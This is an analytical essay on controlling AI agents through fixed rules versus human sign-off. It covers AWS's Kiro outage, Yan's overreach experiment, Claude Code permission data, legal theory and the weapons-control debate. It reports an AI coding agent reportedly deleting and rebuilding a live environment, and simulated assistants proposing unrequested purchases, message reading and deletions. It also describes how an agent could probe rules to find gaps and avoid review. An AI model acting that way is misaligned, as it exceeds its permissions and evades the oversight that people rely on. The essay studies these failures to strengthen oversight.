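In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave Kiro the same permissions as the engineer who ran it, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

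Amazon disputed this account in February 2026. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon has not said publicly what Kiro did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted a live environment. The Financial Times attributed a further outage to AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS entirely false. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, a spokesperson later told the news site that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

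According to Amazon, a rule failed because the engineer's role allowed more than it should have, and a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether a person or an agent had requested it. But approval was also missing or ineffective. The company says Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. An AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro didn't ask, although the public accounts don't confirm this. A colleague who saw a list of everything Kiro was about to delete might well have objected.

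Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. If a colleague reviews only the access and not each command, this is not sign-off as defined here. The colleague could agree that an engineer needs access to Cost Explorer without learning that an agent plans to delete it.

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes this as a new requirement on top of ordinary code review. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that less senior engineers did not need such approval. It said only one of the incidents involved an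 AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

Amazon does seem to have made some change to approvals. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which the executive responsible for the site's infrastructure promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. According to a Business Insider report relayed by NDTV, for 90 days engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two people to review each change, and an automated system would enforce the company's central reliability rules. These reports are compatible with Amazon's denial if the requirement applied to everyone who changed those systems, because Amazon denied only that there were requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

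The March incidents also had more than one kind of cause. Amazon says that in the one involving AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer was in control but relied on the tool for the facts. An outage on March 5, in which 6.3 million orders were lost, followed a change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, according to internal documents described by NDTV. Amazon apparently had an approval procedure, but nothing forced the change to go through it.

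## Rules and approvals compared on the same requests

Amazon's outages involved overly broad permissions and missing or skipped approvals, so they can't show which method works better. Comparing the methods requires an experiment in which different people control the same agent in different ways. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports one such experiment, run in August with 113 people from outside the software industry.

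### Yan's experiment

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls *overreach*. For example, the assistant proposed to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet. Yan did not tell participants which actions were overreach.

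One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this model never blocked anything itself. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

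| | Approval of every action | Model review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, because writing them used up much of the time participants saved by seeing fewer prompts.

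The rules let little overreach through on their own, and participants approved most of what ran. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Together, they faced 245 cases of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 when asked, bringing the total that ran to 148.

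Participants who reviewed every action allowed 40% of overreach, while rule-writers approved 67% of the prompts their "ask" rules produced. If the rule-writers had approved 40% of their prompts, their group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the group with no rules. Part of the gap in approval rates may be a selection effect, since strict participants who wrote "never" didn't see those prompts. But selection can't explain why the rule-writers blocked less overreach overall, because that total includes everything their "never" rules blocked. Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

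Some of the rule-writers also approved actions similar to ones they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, all participants had answered questions about such actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take that kind of action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. When the prompt appeared, participants approved 24 of the 56.

More participants could have chosen a "never" rule for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so the rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it. If all of them had, with everything else unchanged, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 40%. Good rules were harder to choose for the other categories, because each included both necessary actions and overreach. A spending limit would have made things worse, because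 the necessary airport ride cost $35, more than either of the unrequested purchases ($12 and $25).

These results come from a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's own money or messages at risk. The groups were small. Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote its own rules, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the randomly assigned participants, self-written rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of every action, so the later recruits did not create the result. But only 16 of these participants wrote rules.

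It's also debatable whether all seven actions were mistakes. One was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed it. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would be glad of it.

The study's results apply more to permission settings that individual users choose for their own agents than to rules that administrators write for an organization, such as service control policies or quotas. Yan's participants each wrote four broad rules for an assistant they had not yet seen at work. An administrator can study a month of past requests, test a rule on them and revise it, and can use narrower conditions than "spend money".

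### Why people caught 60% here and 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment

The participants who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of overreaching actions, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Nobody has run both tasks with the same people, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The largest difference may be that Anthropic's testers had to notice that a command was dangerous to refuse it, while Yan's participants could refuse a lounge pass simply because they didn't want one. Yan's participants were selective: 79% refused a public post about their travels, but only 12% refused the call to the airport, and they let 94% of the necessary actions through. Yan's task gave people many chances to apply their own preferences, which Anthropic's experiment rarely did.

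The prompts also differed between the two studies. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, so each prompt interrupted another task. Yan described every action in a short plain sentence, while the testers had to read commands. Each tester saw only one planted command, but seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. A participant who had just refused to let the assistant read her messages therefore had reason to look closely at its next request.

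The number of prompts probably mattered less. Yan's participants saw at most 18, but Anthropic's testers did far worse even early in a session, before they had seen many. If anything, the testers should have done better, because professional testers should understand commands better than people outside the software industry understand an assistant. But the testers may also be more used to clicking through prompts.

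Neither figure is a general rate at which people catch problems. An approver who reviews 20 large purchases a day, each with a price and a stated purpose, works in conditions closer to Yan's. An engineer who answers 40 command prompts during a task is closer to Anthropic's testers.

### Rules that permit almost anything

Yan's participants mostly declined to decide anything in advance, but many developers who use Claude Code write rules that do. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for *interpreters*, programs that run code in a language such as Python. Interpreter rules are broader than they look, because a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent write a Python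 program that deletes files, rents machines or does anything else the user's account permits.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of active users had a rule that permits nearly any command. If they are shares of all active users, the figure is 48%, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that barely restricts the agent. Anthropic also says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

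The evidence mostly points to the circumstances in which users write rules as the cause, rather than to rules in general or the people who write them. A developer usually adds a broad rule because prompts keep interrupting her work. The rule helps her immediately, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on colleagues who share the same systems. A narrow rule takes more thought and may have to be extended the next day, when the agent runs a different script. An administrator who writes rules for a whole organization isn't interrupted by the prompts. She is also more likely to have a colleague review the rules, and she may have to answer for any damage.

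But administrators face a similar temptation. Other teams complain when a rule is too strict, whereas nobody complains about one that is too loose until something goes wrong. No study comparable to Yan's has tested administrators, so how much better they do is unknown.

The form of the rule contributes too. An allow rule in Claude Code matches the text of a command, and the text "python" reveals almost nothing about what the program will do. Even a careful author can't fix this with better text and needs another kind of rule, such as a limit on which files and network addresses any program can reach. Anthropic's auto mode suspends broad allow rules like this one, so the commands still go to the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when she leaves auto mode.

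### When it pays to write a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed a similar choice in law. A legislature can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or it can forbid driving at an "excessive" speed and let courts decide what that means. Kaplow calls the first a *rule* and the second a *standard*. The difference is that officials decide what a rule requires before people act and what a standard requires afterwards.

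Rules take more work to make than standards, because the legislature has to gather the facts and settle the limit in advance. But standards are harder to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would decide and every court has to work it out. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a situation comes up, since the work of making the rule is spread over more cases. When cases are rare and varied, a legislature writing a rule would waste effort on situations that never occur. Kaplow also argues that a rule can have dozens of conditions, and that the legislature decides how much precision is worth the work.

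Human approval resembles a legal standard, because the approver decides what matters when she sees the request. But courts usually judge conduct that has already happened, while an approver decides beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to predict her answer. She does most of the work of judging each case.

If a rule takes *W* hours to write, review and test, and each approval takes *a* hours, the rule saves work once it has settled more than *W*/*a* requests. Suppose *W* is 40 hours. For small requests that take two minutes each to approve, the rule starts saving work after 1,200 requests, which the organization in the running example receives within a day. For very large reservations, which take 24 minutes each to review, the rule starts saving work after 100 requests, or 20 months if the organization gets five a month. By then AWS will probably have introduced new machines, and someone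 will have had to amend the rule.

The cost of mistakes matters as well as working time. A rule that saves 40 hours of review but lets through one pointless $191,000 reservation wastes more money than it saves. The case for human sign-off is strongest for large purchases, because mistakes there cost the most and the reviewer's knowledge of the project is most useful.

AI agents make far more requests than people do, which favors rules. But model-based review greatly reduces the work of judging each request, which weakens Kaplow's argument that frequency favors rules. An organization might once have written a fixed rule only because nobody had time to judge 2,000 requests a day. It can now have a model judge them, if it accepts the model's errors.

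### What rules and approvals miss together

Most organizations use both methods, with rules that refuse some requests and ask rules that send others to a person. The share of harmful requests that gets past both is

share missed = (1 − f)(1 − eq)

In this example, the rules refuse a share f = 0.6 of harmful requests, a share e = 0.5 of the rest reach a human reviewer, and she refuses a share q = 0.6 of those. These values are illustrative, and no study has measured them for requests for computing resources. Of 100 harmful requests, the rules refuse 60. Half of the remaining 40 reach the reviewer, who refuses 12 and approves eight. The other 20 get through without her review, so 28 harmful requests get through in total.

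| Change to the illustrative values | Share missed |
|---|---|
| No change | 28% |
| The reviewer refuses every harmful request she sees (q = 1) | 20% |
| Every remaining harmful request reaches her (e = 1) | 16% |
| The rules refuse more (f = 0.8) | 14% |
| The reviewer does only as well as Anthropic's testers (q = 0.136) | 37% |

Even a perfect reviewer would miss 20% in this example, because some harmful requests never reach her. Sending her every request would let her see those too, but it would also bring her many more harmless ones, and Turan's model suggests that her attention would suffer. If e doubled to 1 and q fell by half to 0.3, the share missed would still be 28%.

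The same terms describe Yan's results, with overreach in place of harmful requests. For participants who wrote rules, f was about 0.13, e was 0.93 and q was 0.33, so 60% of the overreach ran. For those who approved everything case by case, f was 0, e was 1 and q was 0.60, so 40% ran. The self-written rules refused too little overreach to offset the rule writers' higher approval rate at the prompts.

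An organization that wants to estimate q should measure it on requests that have already passed the rules. These may be harder to judge than the ones the rules stopped, just as Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed. A reviewer's score on a general test may therefore overstate how much she adds to the rules.

### One gap or many scattered mistakes

Two controls with the same average error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose harmful requests come in ten equally common kinds. A rule covers nine of them but has no clause for AWS's "trn" machines, so it misses 10% on average. A reviewer also misses 10%, but at random. If an agent makes 20 harmful requests of the same kind, the rule misses all 20 if they are for "trn" machines and none otherwise, while the reviewer misses about two on average whatever the kind.

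On average, two of the 20 get through either way. The reviewer will almost certainly refuse at least one of the first few, which alerts her that something is wrong. With the rule, there is a 90% chance that none gets through and a 10% chance that all 20 do. In the second case, there is no refusal to alert anyone, and the rule will admit every similar request until someone amends it. An agent that tries different kinds of machine after each refusal will eventually find the gap and can then keep using it.

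This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault defeats every check that relies on the same rule or component. Adding a reviewer may not help, because if the ask rule also omits "trn" machines, none of these requests will reach her. In the formula, e = 0.5 could mean that she sees half the requests of every kind, or that she sees all of some kinds and none of the others. The average is the same, but in the second case an agent can avoid review every time by making only the kinds of requests she doesn't see.

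Yan also built software with this weakness. A language model reads a tool's description once, assigns labels such as "delete" or "spend", and stores them. The user's rules then apply to the labels. In a test with simulated "never" rules, labeling mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Each mistake would exempt every later call to that tool, and the user would have no reason to suspect it, because her rule would still read "never".

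Rules have the advantage that once somebody finds a fault, one amendment fixes it for all future requests, whereas a reviewer who has missed a request can miss the next one too. Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. Two reviewers who read the same misleading summary may both approve it, and all 31 of Yan's rule-writers who received a prompt about the call to the airport allowed it.

An organization can reduce the risk by sending the reviewer a small random sample of the requests that the rules allowed. If each day she checked 20 of the 1,980 requests she doesn't normally see, she would eventually come across a "trn" machine that no rule had flagged. This works better for repeated requests than for a one-off reservation of 64 machines, which would probably not be in the sample.

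### Dividing the work by stakes and reversibility

Official guidance on AI agents recommends using both methods, and reserving human approval for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo. The fullest statement is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in May 2026. It calls for human supervision, approval and review "particularly where actions have high impact or are difficult to reverse", such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also advises organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match.

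The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well when the stakes are high. They say designers or operators should decide when human approval is necessary, a decision "not delegated to the agentic AI system". For everything else, they recommend fixed limits, including lists of forbidden actions and constraints that an agent cannot override.

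The agencies also warn about common-mode failure, though they don't use that term. They advise against relying on a single security mechanism and note that an incomplete or outdated list of permitted actions may give agents access they shouldn't have. Their suggestion of approval by several agents has the same weakness if the agents run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

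In the running example, the two requests look much alike but differ in reversibility. A rule could handle the launch of the 64 machines because someone can stop them an hour later, but the purchase of the reservation needs a person's approval because it is irreversible. The guidance doesn't specify how many machines or dollars count as high impact, so each organization has to set its own threshold. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and one that followed this advice strictly would have few high-stakes requests to approve.

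In July, ASD (2026) repeated the recommendation to combine minimal permissions for agents with human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly tells government bodies to make sure humans can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight provision in the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The provision covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires human approval of individual actions only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where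 at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

An organization could therefore comply with Article 14 by combining automatic rules with a person who monitors the system and can halt it. That is enough for many purposes, but halting the system would not recover the price of the reservation. An agent that rents machines for research would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway. One category covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system meant only for automation or efficiency is not a safety component.

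The same amendment postponed the duties, so Article 14 does not yet apply. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. High-risk systems already in use by then will be covered only if their designs later change significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

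## What would count as meaningful human authority over computing

An organization could appoint an overseer with all the abilities Article 14 requires and still be unsure how much she controls, partly because "control" can mean several things that don't always occur together.

### Four things called control

Suppose the agent buys its reservation of 64 machines under a limit of 100, and the organization wants to know who controlled the purchase. The engineer who set the limit in January helped *cause* it, since a limit of 16 would have stopped it. The administrator on duty could have *prevented* it by revoking the agent's credentials, although she didn't know about it. The head of research wants to buy machines only for experiments that are worth the price, and the purchase *followed her reasons* if it would not have gone ahead for a worthless experiment. The finance manager has to *answer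 for* the $191,000.

These could be four different people. Causing an outcome matters least for authority, because a typing error can also cause a purchase. The power to prevent something is little use to a person who doesn't know it is happening. Even the head of research may have been lucky. If the experiment was good but nothing would have stopped a bad one, she got a result that suited her without controlling it.

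### Responding to reasons, and tracing back to a person

The best-known attempt to say which kind of control matters is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it would respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise, and if that process is the person's own. Someone acting under a coercive threat fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper extends the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

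The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Good results aren't enough, because the condition also concerns what the system would have done if things had been different. In simplified form, if R is a reason for the system to do A:

- if R held, the system would do A;
- if R did not hold, the system would not do A.

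Their example of a failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, yet she is responsible for it because she chose to drink before driving.

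A rule that agents may reserve at most 16 machines does poorly on tracking if its purpose is to prevent waste. It refuses 64 machines for an excellent experiment as well as for a worthless one, and allows ten for any experiment, because it responds to size, which is only a proxy for waste. If the purpose is only to keep each purchase small, the same rule tracks it almost perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant can also disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition. They add that designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes, away from cyclists. An organization could similarly confine agents to an account in which every possible purchase is cheap, so that a crude rule would rarely do harm.

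Tracing a rule to a person who understands its effects is easy while its author is still available and knows what the rule now governs. An engineer who set a limit with human researchers in mind understood how it would affect them, but perhaps not how it would affect an agent that works all night.

Sign-off has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to automated rules. A reviewer can respond to reasons that nobody thought to write down, if she learns the relevant facts and pays attention. The counterfactual test is whether she would have refused a bad action, and most of Anthropic's testers would not have. Tracing an action to her by the name on the approval proves little if she couldn't tell what the command would do.

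The two methods also tend to serve different people's reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, distinguishes the driver's proximal reasons from the distal reasons of people further up the chain of design and operation. A rule mostly carries the distal reasons of whoever adopted it, while a permission prompt adds the user's proximal reasons. The tracking condition doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) presents a deeper version of this difficulty. If a good reason is a reason for anyone to act, as some moral theories hold, then the fact that a system responds to it can't show whose reasons the system is following. Everyone has a reason to avoid waste, for example, so a system that avoids it may not be under any particular person's control.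 The tracing condition has to identify the person in control.

Combining rules and sign-off can leave a gap that neither would have alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide how to use it responsibly, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it. Similarly, whoever writes an ask rule may set a loose threshold because an approver will look at the large requests, while the approver assumes that any request reaching her has already passed a serious check.

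### The same choice in the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons policy, coined it as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". People in that debate have argued for years about whether control lies in the decision on each strike or in the planning, rules and limits around it.

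Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued for looking at the wider targeting process. He concluded that in many situations states could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if they followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, made a broader argument based on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases, starting with the commander's objectives and moving on to selecting targets and choosing means. Ekelhof writes that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

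Ekelhof's clearest example is in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already identified the compound, checked that it is a lawful target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it, and satellite signals then guide the bomb. The pilot probably never sees the target, and doesn't gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis. If human control meant a well-informed decision at the moment of release, this ordinary mission might not have it. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across the people in the process, and that the useful question is whether the military organization as a whole controls its critical decisions.

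The strongest case for control over each strike is in a background paper by Article 36 (2016), which predates Ekelhof's work by two years and so doesn't answer her directly. The paper mainly argues that commanders should make legal judgments about each strike rather than a whole campaign. The laws of war require people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, weigh the expected military advantage against harm to civilians, and call off the attack if circumstances change. If commanders made these judgments only for a whole campaign, they could approve a large operation that was lawful on balance but contained many unlawful strikes. Autonomous weapons make this more likely, because people using a machine that moves from target to target over a wide area may be tempted to call the whole sequence one attack. The paper adds that a larger area and a longer period of operation reduce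 control in any given environment, since people enter and leave, and the commander's intentions may change.

An organization could widen what a single approval covers in this way. The approver first signs off on each launch, then on a project's launches for the week, then on its budget for the quarter. Each of these is called approval, but each time she knows less about what will run. Even her approval of a single reservation covers 72 hours in which the agent may run many different programs.

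Yet Ekelhof's example supports policy-as-code less than it may seem to. The people upstream of her pilot examined that particular compound, but when a rule lets the agent buy 64 machines because the limit is 100, nobody upstream has examined the purchase. Her argument shows that someone other than the person who takes the final step can sign off earlier, which is a reason to have someone approve the experiment before the agent requests any machines. Roorda comes closer to defending general rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control doesn't require someone close to the action, but object that he trusts existing procedures too much, because a commander may follow all of them without understanding what the weapon can do.

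The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. In a commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's early proponents writes that human control includes the processes and doctrines around a weapon, and was never meant to require physical control of it. Ekelhof warns that a decision at one point in the chain can limit the control of everyone further down, and that software which selects what data people see may be as influential as a weapon. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, now extend Article 36's concern to earlier stages of targeting too. They call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for recommending targets until there are international rules, even though a person may still approve each strike.

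Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose a compromise with five levels of human control over weapons. At the first and highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person can only intervene to stop the attack, and at the fifth, nobody is involved after planning. They would require the top two levels by default and allow the others only through exceptions written as specific rules. Approving an agent's request for computing resources corresponds to the third level, so it would need an exception under this standard. At the second level, the agent would instead propose 4, 16 or 64 machines, with the likely results of each, and a person would choose.

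Lives are at stake in the weapons debate, and the laws of war place duties on the people who decide on attacks. No comparable law covers renting computers, so an organization is much freer to rely on automated rules when a mistake would do little harm.

### How a required reviewer can protect a bad system

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a weak check can be worse than none, contrary to what defenders of sign-off usually assume. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use in decisions about sentencing, welfare and policing. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. They suggested that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, be free to disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

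Green finds that people mostly can't do what these policies rely on them to do. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several US jurisdictions departed from the advice of risk-assessment software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended for release. More information doesn't reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

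Second, he argues that an oversight requirement makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but it let judges consult the score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The requirement also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and warns against making the overseer a scapegoat.

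This could happen with computing. Suppose having an approver makes an organization feel safe enough to let its agents make ten times as many purchases, with the same share of bad ones. The approver would then have to stop 90% of the bad purchases just to keep losses from rising.

But a formal power to refuse can be valuable even if the approver seldom uses it well. Suppose one in 20 requests for a $191,000 reservation is pointless, and the approver catches only 13.6% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. She would still save about $1,300 per request on average, for 24 minutes of work, as long as she rarely refused a useful experiment. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His most pessimistic evidence also concerns software that institutions adopt because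 it predicts better than their staff, whereas an approver may have information that the agent lacks.

The other part of the reply is accountability. Article 36 describes the human decision to activate a weapon as the likely starting point for any investigation, even if the fault lies elsewhere. Without such a decision, investigators may struggle to find anyone whose job was to consider the outcome. This answers Green only if the investigation can move on from the approver to the people who set her workload and chose the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, emphasize that people in such positions can have many roles, so an organization ought to decide whether it wants an approver to catch errors, take responsibility or do something else. If she is there to answer questions afterwards, the organization shouldn't count her as a safeguard against errors.

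Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithmic system in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and that the public review and approve the justification before the agency may use the system. He doesn't want to remove human oversight and leave algorithms to run alone. A company could adopt the core of this proposal by measuring how often its approvers refuse planted bad requests before it relies on their approval to let agents buy anything.

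### A five-part test

A practical test can draw on all these arguments. It applies to a particular person and a particular class of decisions, such as purchases of more than 32 machines. She has meaningful authority over them if:

1. she understands what she is deciding;
2. she can foresee its main effects;
3. she can refuse the action or reverse it;
4. no party outside her control can override her;
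5. others can hold her to account.

The first, second and fifth parts come from the tracing condition. The third is the power to prevent an outcome, which she loses here once the purchase is made. When someone fails the fourth part, the reason helps identify who else may hold the authority. If her manager can overrule her, he may hold it, and the organization should apply the test to him. If a rule refuses a purchase outright, the authority to permit it belongs to whoever can change the rule.

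The list omits tracking because the test covers what a person is able to do, which she may not actually do. The test also requires one person to pass every part. Someone persuaded by Ekelhof might let a group pass together, with a lawyer supplying one part and an engineer another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept only some such groups, since they want at least one member who understands the system and knows she is responsible for it.

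Here is one reading of how the test applies to five cases:

| Case, and whose authority is in question | Understands | Foresees effects | Can refuse or reverse | Safe from override | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rule, author has left (current administrator) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Provider's default nobody chose (customer's administrator) | No | No | Only once she notices it | No | Disputed |
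| Reviewer who approves everything | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer penalized for delay | Yes | Yes | Formally | Disputed | Yes |
| Rule its owner can't read but has tested | Disputed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the engineer who wrote the 16-machine limit has left the company, and the limit still works well. As worded, the tracing condition can be met by one person in the system's "design history" who understood it, so his understanding might be enough. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that the point of tracing is to have people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and he can no longer do so. Statutes keep their authority after the legislators who passed them have died, but a living legislature can repeal them. By that standard, however well the rule works, it is under human authority only if a current employee knows she owns it and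 can explain what it is for.

Human authority is harder to establish over a provider's default, because the provider and the customer each understand only part of the situation. AWS's engineers know what the default FullAWSAccess policy permits but not which agents the customer runs, and a customer's administrator who has never looked at the policy hasn't made a decision about it. She can replace it, though the provider may change other defaults without consulting her. Van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots supports the claim that people have a duty to check a system before they rely on it and may be responsible if they don't. This is narrower than the view some would take that customers accept a service's defaults by signing up. Under the narrower claim, the administrator may be answerable for the default without having had real authority over it.

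A reviewer who approves every request may not be paying attention, or she may have had nothing to refuse. Under European data-protection guidance that Green discusses, her decisions would count as automated if she agreed with the system too often. Green objects that a system which needs frequent overrides should be repaired or abandoned. As with Claude Code's users, the approval rate alone can't show whether she is paying attention. If about one in 50 requests was pointless, the chance that a month of 400 requests contained none is roughly 0.03%, so approving them all would be strong evidence that she wasn't paying attention. It would be much weaker evidence if the rules had already removed nearly all the bad requests. If authority means having the power to refuse, she had it all along, but on Fischer and Ravizza's theory she lacks the relevant kind of control if the process behind her approvals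 would never respond to a reason.

Time pressure can weaken a reviewer's authority even if she understands her work, may refuse any request and is never overruled. If her bonus shrinks whenever a request waits more than ten minutes, approval becomes the safe choice when she is unsure. A mild deadline doesn't remove her authority, though the threat of dismissal for missing one probably would. Opinions will differ on the cases in between, but the manager who set the penalty should share responsibility for the approvals that result from it. The manager could also pause the ten-minute limit whenever she asks the requester a question.

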